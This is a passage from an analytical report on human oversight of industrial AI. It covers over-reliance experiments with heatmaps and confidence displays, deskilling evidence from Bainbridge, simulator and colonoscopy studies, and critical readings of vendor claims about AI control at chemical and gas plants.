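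With heatmaps, workers overruled only 1.4% of the software's correct scores, and the error rate fell to about 1.4%. Nearly three-quarters of them performed better than the software. On average, they caught the same share of defects as the software did, so their advantage came from approving good boards that it had rejected.

The main problem in this experiment was too little reliance on the software. The result for over-reliance is encouraging, but every worker saw the software make errors on the same five images, and errors on five others might have been harder to spot. No group worked without the software, so the experiment can't show whether the score alone was better or worse than no help. One board in seven was defective, far more than these workers would normally see, and people may look more carefully when they expect frequent defects.

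### Where explanations did not help

Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 113 radiologists, who looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps explaining the software's scores improved the radiologists' balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%. With heatmaps, radiologists followed correct scores more often (82.1% of the time, up from 72.4%), but they also overruled wrong scores less often (50.8%, down from 57.7%).

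The X-ray results also show why a simple error count can mislead. The software alone was wrong on about 10% of the images, and radiologists with heatmaps were wrong on about 21%. Yet the radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions, while the software found 71.4%. The radiologists accepted many false alarms to miss fewer lesions, which is reasonable if a false alarm leads to another scan and a miss leaves a cancer untreated. A plant should likewise weigh missed defects and rejected good parts separately before concluding that reviewers make things worse.

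Other medical studies have had mixed results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 53 of which dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. Of these, 38 reported that such features made the software easier to interpret and diagnoses more accurate, while 22 found that some formats increased mental effort or led people to rely on the software too much. At least seven studies therefore found both benefits and drawbacks. The studies were very different from one another, and many took place in controlled settings, so these counts don't show how likely an explanation is to help.

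Senoner and colleagues also cite an earlier study of hospital diagnosis in which explanations added only 1.5 percentage points to accuracy. They suggest that participants may have lost trust because its researchers also showed them deliberately biased software. Factory software can also become biased after a change of lighting or supplier, so the smaller figure may be more realistic for some plants.

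A likely reason for the success at Siemens is that workers could check the explanation by looking at the spot the heatmap marked on the board and seeing whether a component was missing. On the moulding line, highlighting the high peak in the pressure curve would only direct the coordinator to the false reading, so suggesting that they weigh a housing would help more.

### Showing how confident the software is

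A confidence figure can help a reviewer decide where to look. Suppose the software that is right 95% of the time can sort its 1,000 judgements into 900 that are 98% reliable and 100 that are 68% reliable. The reviewer who raised the error rate to 6.75% by reviewing everything now accepts the 900 and examines only the 100. The 900 contain 18 errors. In the other 100, the reviewer leaves about 13 of the 32 errors uncorrected and adds about three. The total is about 34 errors, or 3.4%, which is about half the earlier rate.

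The gain depends on how well the software separates its confident judgements from its doubtful ones, and nobody examines the 18 errors it makes with high confidence. The reviewer may also do worse on the doubtful cases. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) reports experiments on advice for steering ships to avoid collisions. The researchers made the advice wrong more often on difficult problems because they expected real software to behave that way. If people find the same problems difficult, 60% is too optimistic.

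A recommendation may be worse than none for the least reliable judgements. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research in which aids could harm performance when they were less than about 70% to 75% reliable. The 100 doubtful judgements in this example fall below that range. A plant could test whether coordinators do better on such cases if the screen shows the measurements without a suggested answer.

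The Siemens workers who saw only a score already had something like a confidence figure but still overruled too many correct judgements. They might have done better if they had known that the software was right on 97.5% of the boards, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Planting test faults

Airports test security staff by mixing images of fake weapons in with the real luggage. A plant could similarly test its coordinator by slipping a known defective housing into the line without an alarm, or by sending a recorded exception with a wrong diagnosis. The results from Bahner and colleagues suggest that it would need both kinds of test, because practice with missed faults did not protect people against wrong diagnoses.

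Their experiment supports this only as training. It doesn't show how long the effect lasts, or whether coordinators would start to treat real exceptions as tests. A test must also be safe to fail. If a coordinator accepts a planted recommendation to lower the holding pressure, the software has to block the command and reveal the test before the setting changes.

Planted faults would also measure over-reliance in the plant's own staff, which few other methods can do because real software errors are rare and often go unnoticed. To estimate a 60% overruling rate to within ten percentage points, a plant needs about 92 planted faults. At one per shift and 20 shifts a month, testing a single coordinator would take more than four months. Pooling results from several coordinators would be quicker but could hide one who accepts everything.

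### Recording a judgement before the advice appears

The software could instead hide its diagnosis until the coordinator has recorded their own. Designs that make people think through a recommendation before accepting it are called "cognitive forcing". Senoner and colleagues mention this as one of the remedies that earlier researchers proposed, but they did not test it at Siemens.

It is appealing because disagreement between two independent judgements reveals errors. Suppose the coordinator is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions and the software on 5%, and that their errors are unrelated. The two then disagree on 14% of questions and are both wrong on only 0.5%. If a physical check, such as weighing a housing, settles every disagreement correctly, the error rate falls from the software's 5% to 0.5%.

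The coordinator and the software will often make related errors, though. A coordinator who looks only at the pressure curve may reach the same wrong answer as the software, so coordinators should inspect the housings before recording a diagnosis.

Recording a judgement first also gives the coordinator regular practice in diagnosis, but it slows the response. The plant could reserve this step for exceptions that pass the time test with minutes to spare, such as the pressure peak.

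## Long-term studies of skill loss

Participants in the experiments on over-reliance used the software for a few hours. A coordinator may work with an orchestrator for years, which raises the risk of deskilling. Deskilling is the loss of the ability to do a task unaided because software now does it.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* also makes the classic case for expecting skill loss. It builds on her objection that designers leave people the tasks they can't automate, mainly watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Suppose the moulding line has 11 deviations an hour and the orchestrator settles ten. A coordinator who used to deal with 88 in an eight-hour shift now gets only the eight that the software couldn't or wasn't allowed to settle.

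Operators need skill in manual control to take over a process. Experienced operators can move it to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while beginners make it overshoot and undershoot the target. The sense of how much to adjust, and when, fades without use, so an expert who has only monitored the process for years may control it like a beginner. That operator will also struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from a clumsy correction.

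Operators also have to work out what is wrong. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and Bainbridge argues that they learn how a process works only by acting on it and seeing the results. A classroom course without practical exercises is therefore a poor substitute. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the plant. Those who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, but a person called to a sudden fault has no time for that.

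Operators take over when something has already gone wrong and the process needs unusual actions. They should therefore be more skilled and less busy than average, but automation has given them less practice. As the automation improves, they take over less often and get even less practice. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

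She excludes plants with frequent alarms, where operators get plenty of experience in their normal work. Eight exceptions a shift might keep a coordinator good at diagnosing common faults, but one a month probably would not. Her five-page paper bases its argument on scattered studies and doesn't measure how fast skills fade.

### Lost skills, missing skills and different skills

"Deskilling" is often used loosely for situations that call for different remedies. A coordinator who set holding pressures by hand for 15 years and now hesitates has lost a skill, and refresher practice may restore it. A coordinator hired after the orchestrator arrived may never have learned to set them and needs full training. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that the new automated systems, then monitored by former manual operators, relied on skills that later generations could not be expected to have.

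The job may also need different skills. A coordinator no longer has to correct the mould temperature many times a shift, but has to judge whether a pressure reading is believable. A test of temperature correction would show a decline even if the coordinator had become better at the current job. Before measuring skill loss, a plant has to decide which tasks people must still be able to do when the software fails.

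Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) describes how computerisation moved operators in American pulp and paper mills from the machines to control rooms. One operator told her he used to know how a boiler was running from its sound. Zuboff called such abilities "action-centred" skills, because people learn and use them through physical contact with the work. The control room required "intellective" skills, which meant reasoning from symbols on a screen about equipment the operator could not see or touch.

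Zuboff argued that the outcome depended partly on whether managers used computers only to replace human work or also gave operators the new data and the authority to learn from it. Her interviews and observations are good evidence of how people experienced the change. She did not test the same operators' abilities before and after it, so her study can't show how much skill they lost or gained.

An orchestrator also interprets the data on the screen, so it can take over much of the reasoning that Zuboff's operators had to learn. Some of the older, physical skills, such as inspecting housings by hand, may therefore be among the most valuable to keep.

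### Forgetting how to start a simulated plant

Laboratory experiments can measure forgetting directly, though usually over weeks. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, taught 240 engineering students to start up WaTrSim, a simulated plant that separates waste water into clean water and gas. In the simplest version, students had three minutes to complete 13 steps in order, such as opening a valve once a tank held more than 200 litres. They also had to check the level in another tank every 50 seconds.

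The initial session lasted two hours. Students practised with a manual and then started the plant four times without it. A week later, three-quarters of them had a refresher of about 30 minutes, which took one of three forms:

- **Practice:** four start-ups with the manual available.
- **Skill test:** one start-up without help, after instructions that stressed how much depended on it.
- **Symbolic rehearsal:** written exercises, such as putting the steps in order, without operating the plant.

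The other students had no refresher. All the students later started the plant again without help. The paper is inconsistent about whether this was one or two weeks after the refresher, so the students who had no refresher had gone two or three weeks without practice.

Frank and Kluge ran the experiment with three procedures, with a different group of 80 students for each. The table gives the average output of purified gas, followed by the share of possible mistakes that students made. The analysis excluded 14 students who had produced too little gas during training.

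| Group | Fixed sequence | Sequence that depends on a temperature | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refresher, best training attempt | 337 litres, 11% | 396 litres, 25% | 490 litres, 27% |
| No refresher, final test | 83 litres, 53% | 19 litres, 67% | 44 litres, 64% |
| Practice, final test | 207 litres, 26% | 106 litres, 35% | 294 litres, 35% |
| Skill test, final test | 135 litres, 39% | 160 litres, 60% | 159 litres, 48% |
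| Symbolic rehearsal, final test | 113 litres, 42% | 1 litre, 60% | 157 litres, 43% |

Without a refresher, output fell by 75% to 95%. These figures overstate the forgetting, because the researchers compared each student's best of four training attempts with a single later attempt. But mistakes also rose sharply. Students who had forgotten the fixed sequence also neglected the side task, checking the other tank an average of 0.3 times out of three, down from 1.9. A coordinator who struggles to take over one machine might miss an exception on another.

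Practice led to the fewest mistakes in all three experiments. Part of its advantage may come from repetition, since the practice group started the plant four times during the refresher and the skill-test group only once. In the experiment where the sequence depended on a temperature, symbolic rehearsal failed. The published figures imply that 17 of the 18 students in that group produced no gas. The three refresher groups combined did not produce significantly more gas in that experiment than the group without a refresher (p = 0.074).

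*Counteracting skill decay* (2014) reported a similar result from two earlier WaTrSim experiments with 68 people each. Practising or demonstrating the start-up preserved the skill. Symbolic rehearsal and a test of procedural knowledge preserved people's knowledge of the procedure, but their ability to carry it out declined moderately. A plant that relies on a written quiz could therefore overestimate its coordinators' skill.

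These experiments don't show how quickly factory staff forget skills. The students had two hours of training, while a coordinator may have years of experience. A Ruhr University Bochum research summary (2022) reports that people with more experience, motivation and cognitive ability are more likely to keep complex skills for a long time. But a coordinator may go much longer than three weeks without meeting a particular fault. WaTrSim also tested memory for a known procedure, which a real plant could put in a manual. The experiments didn't test how well people diagnose unfamiliar faults, a skill that is harder to write down.

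### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The closest before-and-after evidence from an AI system in daily use comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the large bowel that can become cancerous. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The date determined whether the software was on, so doctors who used it on some days still worked without it on others. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

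The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before and the three months after each centre introduced AI, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction.

| Examinations | Number | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unassisted rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before. But the study can't establish that AI caused the fall, because other things changed at the same time.

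The most important change was that the centres performed 1,382 of these examinations in the second period, 74% more than in the first. Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed appointments for people on waiting lists. Those patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed, and the doctors may have been busier. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the researchers had no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which can strongly affect how many adenomas they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and longer-term trends as possible explanations.

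The detection rate with AI in use is another reason for caution. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. But at the Polish centres, doctors using AI found adenomas less often than they had before it was introduced, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. A loss of skill could lower detection both with and without AI, because the software can mark only what the doctor brings into view, but so could a change in patients or workload.

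The centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls. This might mean the best performers had the most skill to lose, but unusually high rates also tend to drop back towards the average by chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed, at 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Three months of part-time AI use seems a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that reliance on AI could make doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without it. If so, a plant with the same problem would need to restore coordinators' attention during unaided work, and more technical training might not help much. Testing people who know the software is off and are trying their hardest could help distinguish lost ability from reduced effort.

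### Later studies of colonoscopy

A longer study did not find the same decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. The researchers analysed 4,712 examinations, matching patients examined with and without AI on their recorded characteristics. The study included 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). In the rooms without AI, doctors who already had high detection rates continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change.

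This study is also observational, and matching can't remove differences that nobody recorded. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the rooms without AI and 16 in the rooms with it. In a letter to the journal, Henry and East (2026) suggest that AI may draw attention away from serious growths and towards trivial ones. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers argue that unrecorded differences between the patients are a more likely explanation, because the cancers averaged about two centimetres across and a doctor would hardly need AI to see them.

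That dispute is about performance while AI is on, but it also matters for measuring skill. If a factory counts only the total defects inspectors find, a rise in the harmless scratches they catch could hide a fall in the dangerous cracks they catch. The factory should track serious defects separately, even though collecting enough of them will take much longer.

*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a later review, describes the evidence on deskilling as inconsistent and cites a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss in skill. Other studies have not clearly confirmed the Polish result, so a plant can treat it as a warning but should not use the six-point fall to predict what will happen to its own staff.

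Colonoscopy is most like visual inspection in a factory, where a person searches an image and software marks suspicious areas, and less like a coordinator's work. The Polish doctors still performed every examination themselves and worked without AI on many days, so they kept practising. An orchestrator removes most routine cases from the coordinator's work, which could lead to greater skill loss. In colonoscopy, the doctor also has to notice that something is wrong, whereas a coordinator usually knows this already and has to work out why.

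### How new coordinators gain expertise

AI can improve the work of beginners and experts while it is available. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received AI devices and fell slightly at the others. Among doctors who started below 40%, 55% of those with access to AI later reached that level, compared with 20% of those without. These results don't show how well the doctors with access to AI would do if it were removed.

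The immediate benefit to trainees can be large. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice*, trainees had a detection rate of 51.5% with AI and 27.2% without it, though the groups were small. An editorial on the veterans' study warned that trainees could come to rely on such help, which would hide their weaknesses until the AI is gone.

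AI might also teach people something they retain. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors trained with AI to doctors trained conventionally, and reported that the AI-trained group later performed better on measures of quality. But the study included only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference.

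Whether a trainee learns from AI probably depends on what they do before they see its answer. On the moulding line, a new coordinator could start with recorded exceptions whose causes the plant has confirmed. The trainee would look at the pressure curve, choose a check such as weighing a housing, receive the result and name a cause. The software would show its diagnosis and the confirmed cause only after that. This would give the trainee the practice and feedback that Bainbridge considers essential. Ruhr University Bochum also lists feedback among the things that help people learn and retain a complex skill.

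Trainees also need to handle ordinary deviations on the real line, including some the orchestrator could settle alone. Otherwise, they would see only rare faults and not learn how a healthy process behaves. A plant could require trainees to diagnose a set number of faults unaided before working a shift alone. This is a more useful measure than months of experience, because a quiet month may contain almost no exceptions.

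### Ways to keep skills alive

Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. In twenty minutes on the moulding line, an operator would face three or four ordinary deviations and produce about 120 housings. If defects rose from 0.1% to 2% during that time, the practice would produce about two extra defective housings a shift. That loss is minor for plastic housings, but a similar rise in defects could be unacceptable for a medicine or an unstable chemical reaction. The guard interlock and other safety systems should stay on throughout.

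Manual running rarely gives coordinators practice with serious faults, because few will happen in a 20-minute period, but simulator drills can. Thirty minutes a month for each of five coordinators would take 30 hours of staff time a year. The plant would also have to pay for the simulator and for people to cover the line. The monthly interval is a guess, since the WaTrSim experiments didn't compare intervals or test experienced staff. A plant could start with monthly drills and hold them more often if coordinators' results declined between sessions.

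According to Bainbridge, a very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to practise fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so drills should also teach general methods, such as checking a suspicious reading against an independent measurement.

The chemical industry has also tried such drills. In *What should I do now?*, Vogel, Conein and colleagues (2025) tested a virtual-reality emergency exercise with 24 trainee technicians, who then made fewer errors and responded faster. In a separate exercise, 45 people practised teamwork skills on the job over three sessions, also with promising results. Some of the improvement may have come from familiarity with the tests. The researchers note that the chemical industry has no standard for refresher training comparable to those in aviation and shipping.

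Coordinators could also rotate through other jobs, spending some weeks changing moulds or maintaining machines, which would keep them in physical contact with the process. But more people would then share the coordinator's post, so each would meet fewer of its rare faults. If five people share it equally and a serious fault happens once a month, each will meet one about every five months. The plant could partly make up for this by having all five work through each serious fault afterwards. The WaTrSim experiments did not test rotation, so the case for it depends mainly on Bainbridge's reasoning about practice.

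Asking coordinators to diagnose each exception before the software shows its own diagnosis, a form of cognitive forcing, would give them practice during normal work. If this takes two extra minutes for each of eight exceptions, it adds 16 minutes to a shift. When an exception is too urgent to wait, the coordinator could diagnose a recording afterwards. Budzyń and colleagues mention cognitive forcing only as a subject for future research, so its value in preventing long-term skill loss is unproven.

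### The missing factory study

To find out whether an orchestrator erodes skill, researchers would need to test how coordinators perform without it, both before it is installed and months or years later. They would also need a comparison group at similar lines without an orchestrator, because skills can change for other reasons. Neither Zuboff's interviews nor the drills run by Vogel and colleagues provide this comparison. Yamamoto, Álvaro and Sandström (2024), in *Challenges in designing a human-centred AI system in manufacturing*, found a related gap in manufacturing research, which includes little on how to design the working relationship between people and AI in practice.

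One plant would struggle to run such a study alone. Suppose coordinators correctly diagnose 80% of recorded faults before installation, and researchers want to detect a fall to 70%. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, they would need roughly 300 diagnoses at each test, or 20 from each of 15 coordinators. They would probably need more, because answers from the same person tend to be alike. The later test would also need new faults of equal difficulty, since coordinators might remember the old ones.

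## Reports, interviews and surveys from working plants

Companies that let AI act on real equipment have described the results in press releases, interviews and trade articles. These accounts show what working plants allow AI to do, but most come from the system's vendor. The plant owner's account usually deserves more weight, although the owner's staff also have reasons to present a project as a success.

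The systems do very different jobs. At a Japanese chemical plant and a Saudi gas plant, software from the automation company Yokogawa controls part of the process directly. At a Siemens electronics factory in Germany, agents help to plan production, according to NVIDIA (2026), which supplies some of the technology. An agent at a Bayer medicine plant retrieves production records, according to IIoT World's *How Much Should Factory AI Do on Its Own?*

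| | ENEOS Materials, Yokkaichi | Aramco, Fadhili | Siemens, Erlangen | Bayer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the software monitors | Liquid level and heat supply in a distillation column | A unit that removes acidic gases from natural gas | Orders, supplies and the set-up of production lines | Records in the plant's data archive |
| What it may do alone | Move two valves | Control the core of the unit | Run planning simulations | Fetch the data that its tools allow |
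| What goes to a person | The decision to stop the AI | Some manual interventions, number not given | Decisions that developers mark for review | Production decisions |
| Reported result | 40% less steam | 10–15% less steam and solvent, about 5% less power | Cost savings of "up to 20%" | Reports available without entering the clean room |
| Who reports it | Yokogawa and plant staff | Yokogawa, with a statement from Aramco | NVIDIA | The supplier of the data software |

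### Two valves at a chemical plant

The Yokkaichi plant makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, and uses a distillation column to separate it from substances with similar boiling points. The liquid in the column has to stay near a target level. Conventional control software could not both hold that level and make good use of waste heat as the weather changed, so operators adjusted two valves by hand. Yokogawa (2022) announced that AI had controlled the valves for 35 days in January and February of that year. The plant then belonged to JSR, which later sold the business that became ENEOS Materials.

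The software learned by trial and error on a simulator based on the plant's design. The companies checked its choices against past and live data, and asked whether experienced operators were satisfied with them. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, which includes interviews with the plant's staff, explains that at this stage operators typed the AI's valve settings into the control system themselves. The software moved the valves directly only after that, and the plant's interlocks stayed in place. This is a sensible way to widen an AI's authority because operators can reject bad suggestions before the software can act on them.

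Yokogawa said in its 2022 announcement that the trial needed only monitoring and that "basically, no human intervention was required". But one of the plant's staff recalled in an interview that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask if they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Both statements can be true if the operators left it running, but a count of interventions would not include the calls. The interview does not cover how the calls ended or whether the operators were right to worry.

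The staff say they can simply stop the AI if something goes wrong, but an operator who phones first may not feel authorized to. If a fault leaves only a minute to act, the call could use up that minute.

Yokogawa (2023) reports that ENEOS Materials formally adopted the software after almost a year of operation with no observed problems. This is good evidence of everyday stability but weaker evidence about rare failures, since a year without one is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about three a year. The operators are now comfortable with the AI, and one staff member puts its reliability at 100%. The experiments on over-reliance suggest that people start to check a system less when they trust it this much.

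The fallback could also get worse over time. Operators had to set these valves by hand before the AI arrived, so if they stop the software, they must return to a skill they now seldom practise. Masataka Masutani, who heads production technology at ENEOS Materials, calls the retirement of experienced staff a challenge for the industry. Plant staff say they can learn new techniques by watching the AI. That may help, but Bainbridge would expect them to need practice at the valves as well.

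Yokogawa calculated the 40% saving in steam by comparing the AI with manual control, and defines the baseline in a footnote as the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. If that were a fifth of the column's total steam use, the total would fall by only 8%. Yokogawa does not explain how the comparison allowed for changes in weather, raw materials or output. Because staff can switch the AI off, the plant could have alternated weeks of AI and manual control and compared the steam used per tonne of butadiene.

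Yokogawa's accounts give different impressions of how much maintenance the AI needs. In 2023 the company said the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown. According to the interview page, a new version, improved with data from the plant, went into use after that shutdown in April 2022. The old model may still have worked, but the year of operation mostly tested its successor. A plant that buys such software should therefore budget for people who can revise and recheck it.

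### A gas plant in Saudi Arabia

Aramco's Fadhili plant uses an amine solvent to remove acidic gases from natural gas. Yokogawa (2025) reports that several coordinated AI agents now control the core of this process. Yokogawa again trained the agents on a simulator and kept the plant's existing safety functions, and it extended their control in three phases. The agents use the same learning method as the software in Yokkaichi, so they are not language models.

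The supplier reports savings of 10% to 15% in amine and steam and about 5% in power. It calls these results initial and says a detailed evaluation was still under way. Aramco praises the project in the same announcement but gives no measurements, so the supplier is the only source for the figures.

Yokogawa also reports a "significant decrease" in manual intervention but gives no number. Halving interventions from 40 a day to 20 would save far more work than halving them from two to one, and operators would still get plenty of practice.

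MEED's *Industrial AI drives a new era of value realisation* (2026) reports that Aramco lets agents act autonomously within guardrails that include a human in the loop. The article is promotional in tone and doesn't make clear what that person does at Fadhili.

### Agents that investigate faults and route work

Yokogawa's software performs closed-loop control, continually adjusting equipment in response to measurements. NVIDIA's Factory Operations Blueprint, a reference design that companies can adapt to their own data and tools, is closer to an orchestrator.

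In the blueprint, a "factory manager" agent built on a language model gives tasks to specialist agents. NVIDIA's example is a line that assembles circuit boards. After a camera system flags a board, one agent inspects it again and another arranges for a robot to take it for repair. A third looks for the cause and writes a report with evidence and a recommended fix. Developers define which decisions an operator must review.

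This is an example design, and NVIDIA demonstrated the robot agent with simulation software. In November 2026 the company was inviting manufacturers to request early access. The example shows how a hand-off could work, but not how often the agents find the right cause on a real line.

The factory that NVIDIA names, Siemens in Erlangen, uses agents to plan production, so better results there would not show that the agents can diagnose a faulty board. When a rush order arrives, they run simulations that weigh costs, existing orders, supplies and line set-ups, so a planner doesn't have to query each system. NVIDIA says this can save "up to 20%" of costs, which could be true even if most orders saved nothing. Siemens owns the factory and supplies the planning software, so it too has an interest in the result.

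The company DeepHow makes AI software that compares video of workers with approved procedures and alerts staff when the work departs from them. DeepHow claims a 3% improvement in first-pass yield, the share of products that pass without rework, at a Foxconn plant, but does not give the starting yield. A rise from 90% to 93% would remove almost a third of failures, while a rise from 60% to 63% would remove about one in 13.

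The company also claims 99% accuracy in recognising critical steps. At that rate, a product with 100 such steps would average about one misjudged step, and a supervisor could receive many false alarms. In the EU, software that evaluates individual workers in this way could count as high-risk under the AI Act.

The Bayer agent has a much narrower role. Engineers connected it to a 15-year-old archive of process data, and staff can now get production reports that used to require a trip into the clean room. The agent reaches the archive through custom tools, each of which defines the data it may request. These limits suit a medicine plant, but they can keep useful evidence from the agent, such as maintenance records that would explain an odd reading.

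Alcon, which makes contact lenses, used software from the same supplier, HighByte, to organise plant data for quality monitoring and predictive maintenance. According to IIoT World, this took less than a month, whereas Alcon's engineers had estimated a year with traditional methods. These figures cover only the time to install the software and don't show whether the lenses improved.

IIoT World's article, which HighByte sponsored, relies on interviews with two HighByte executives. The executives are fairly cautious about autonomy. HighByte's AI assistant proposes about 80% of the work of configuring its data software, and a person accepts or rejects each change. A fully autonomous mode exists, but chief technology officer Aron Semle said, "I don't think we're totally ready for it." He was referring to configuring data connections. Neither of the article's customer examples describes an agent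 that detects an anomaly and hands it to a person.

Success at closed-loop control is therefore little evidence that an agent can investigate faults. The AI in Yokkaichi controls two valves, and the level shows fairly quickly whether it moved them well. If an agent attributes a defect to the wrong machine, the mistake may go uncorrected for weeks, or never be noticed. An agent that investigates faults well would not necessarily control valves well either, because a language model can be too slow for the task, as it was in the laboratory heater test.

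### Why published successes can mislead

A supplier has little reason to announce a trial that failed. Suppose 20 plants install software that has no effect on energy use, and other changes make each plant's result vary with a standard deviation of 5%. The best of the 20 would typically show a saving of about 9%. Announcing only the best results could produce a figure like the 5% power saving at Fadhili, but could not easily produce a 40% saving.

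Large savings can come from the work engineers do before installing the AI, when they often repair sensors, study the process closely and correct old settings. A fair comparison would include a similar unit that received the same work but no AI.

None of the accounts of ENEOS, Fadhili, Bayer or Alcon mentions an independent audit. Japan's industry ministry subsidised the Yokkaichi trial, but that does not verify the results. An auditor would need the raw records from before and after the AI was installed, including the periods when operators had switched it off.

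### Interviews with developers and factory staff

TechTarget cites an unnamed 2026 qualitative study of industrial AI adoption as evidence that few companies use agents in production. Its description closely matches *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people at 12 companies. The interviews were about software development, so they offer only indirect evidence about factory floors.

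The researchers placed each company on a scale from 0 to 5 by the most advanced practice it had integrated into its work. Seven companies were at level 1, where staff use AI assistants. Four were at level 2, where agents carry out limited tasks such as reviewing code. One was at level 3, where people direct several agents that pass tasks to each other. No company had reached the top two levels, where agents build complete software or maintain it by themselves. Four of the 12 were experimenting with more advanced uses than they had put into production.

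The main obstacle for companies was the difficulty of checking the agents' work. Agents often lacked information that was scattered across departments or that the company could not send to an outside model. Tests caught some errors, but a person had to judge whether the output did what the developers intended. Two participants said that for complex or specialised tasks, writing code from scratch was faster than checking what the AI had written. One company with safety obligations required two people to review code. In terms of the hand-off rule, the effort of reviewing the work had offset much of the benefit of handing it off.

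Checking an AI's work may be harder in a factory than in software development, because a moulding line keeps producing during the check, whereas code can wait for review. But an orchestrator issues only a short list of commands, so there is less to check than in an agent's code.

Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues recruited participants through professional networks, which favoured people who already knew about AI, and seven of the companies had more than 1,000 employees. Typical companies may therefore be less advanced. The researchers also relied on what participants told them and did not observe the work.

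Yamamoto and colleagues studied factory AI more directly, but at the design stage. They ran two workshops at a Swedish maker of power distribution equipment that had already built prototype AI models. In the first, in February 2023, engineers and other specialists planned how staff would use a detector for unusual temperatures in casting furnaces. They agreed that the alarm should go first to furnace workers, who would consult process engineers if necessary. The engineers could then call the equipment supplier.

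The plan soon became complicated. A senior worker might diagnose an alarm that a junior one would have to pass on, and an urgent alarm might need a response even if the software's confidence in it was low. The group also worried about false alarms, but it mainly proposed explaining to furnace workers how the system's performance might change, which would not reduce the number of alarms. One participant compared the project to putting up wallpaper before anyone had designed the house.

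No furnace workers took part in that workshop, so the other participants had to guess how furnace workers did their jobs. Ten months later, assembly operators joined a workshop about a camera system for checking their work. They could settle practical questions, such as whether alarms should go to mobile devices. The group decided against mobile alarms because operators stay in one place during assembly, so a fixed screen is enough. It also proposed that when the system has low confidence in a result, it should prompt an operator to check the part and send back the answer.

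The second workshop went better, but the researchers can't say how much of the improvement came from including operators, because they had also changed the exercises and used fewer design questions. Neither workshop tested a finished system, so the study shows how hard hand-offs are to design but not how well these ones worked.

### What a survey answer means

Surveys reach more companies than interviews do, but "uses AI" can mean different things. A company might answer yes because an engineer uses a chatbot, because it has a pilot on one machine, or because software changes settings all day. Tu (2026), in *Foxconn expands AI deployment with smart manufacturing across sites worldwide*, reports "initial results" with AI in injection moulding, machining, circuit-board assembly and scheduling, which could mean either a pilot or routine production. Foxconn also has plans for AI in factory design,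 which would not count as either.

In Yokogawa's 2021 survey of 534 decision makers at 390 manufacturers, 42% expected the use of AI to optimise plant processes to have a significant impact on industrial autonomy within three years. Respondents could hold that view without planning to buy any AI. Some companies were also counted more than once because they had several respondents, and Yokogawa sells the technology in question. The result shows what managers expected in 2021 but does not measure how many plants had such software by 2024.

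A survey of production use should cover events from a set period, such as whether in the past month software at a named plant changed a machine setting without a person's approval, and how many cases, if any, it passed to a person. The answers would distinguish routine use from pilots, and limited autonomy from decision support.

### Measuring hand-offs on a working line

To judge whether its coordinators can do their job, a plant needs to know how many exceptions occur per shift, how quickly people respond, how often they accept the software's advice, and how often they are right to reject it. The accounts of ENEOS, Fadhili, Bayer and Alcon give savings but none of these figures. An orchestrator's log could supply most of them, but each measure can mislead.

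If exceptions on the moulding line fell from eight a shift to four, the software might have become better at resolving deviations, or an engineer might have widened its limits or raised the detection threshold so that it missed more faults. To interpret the fall, the plant would have to compare it with the defects that inspectors or customers found later.

Average response times can hide the worst cases. Suppose a coordinator answers seven exceptions in four minutes each and never sees the eighth. If the log averages only the answered exceptions, it shows four minutes. The share of exceptions resolved before their deadline, here seven out of eight, is more informative. The plant should also time the decision itself, because someone can acknowledge an alert in seconds without looking into it.

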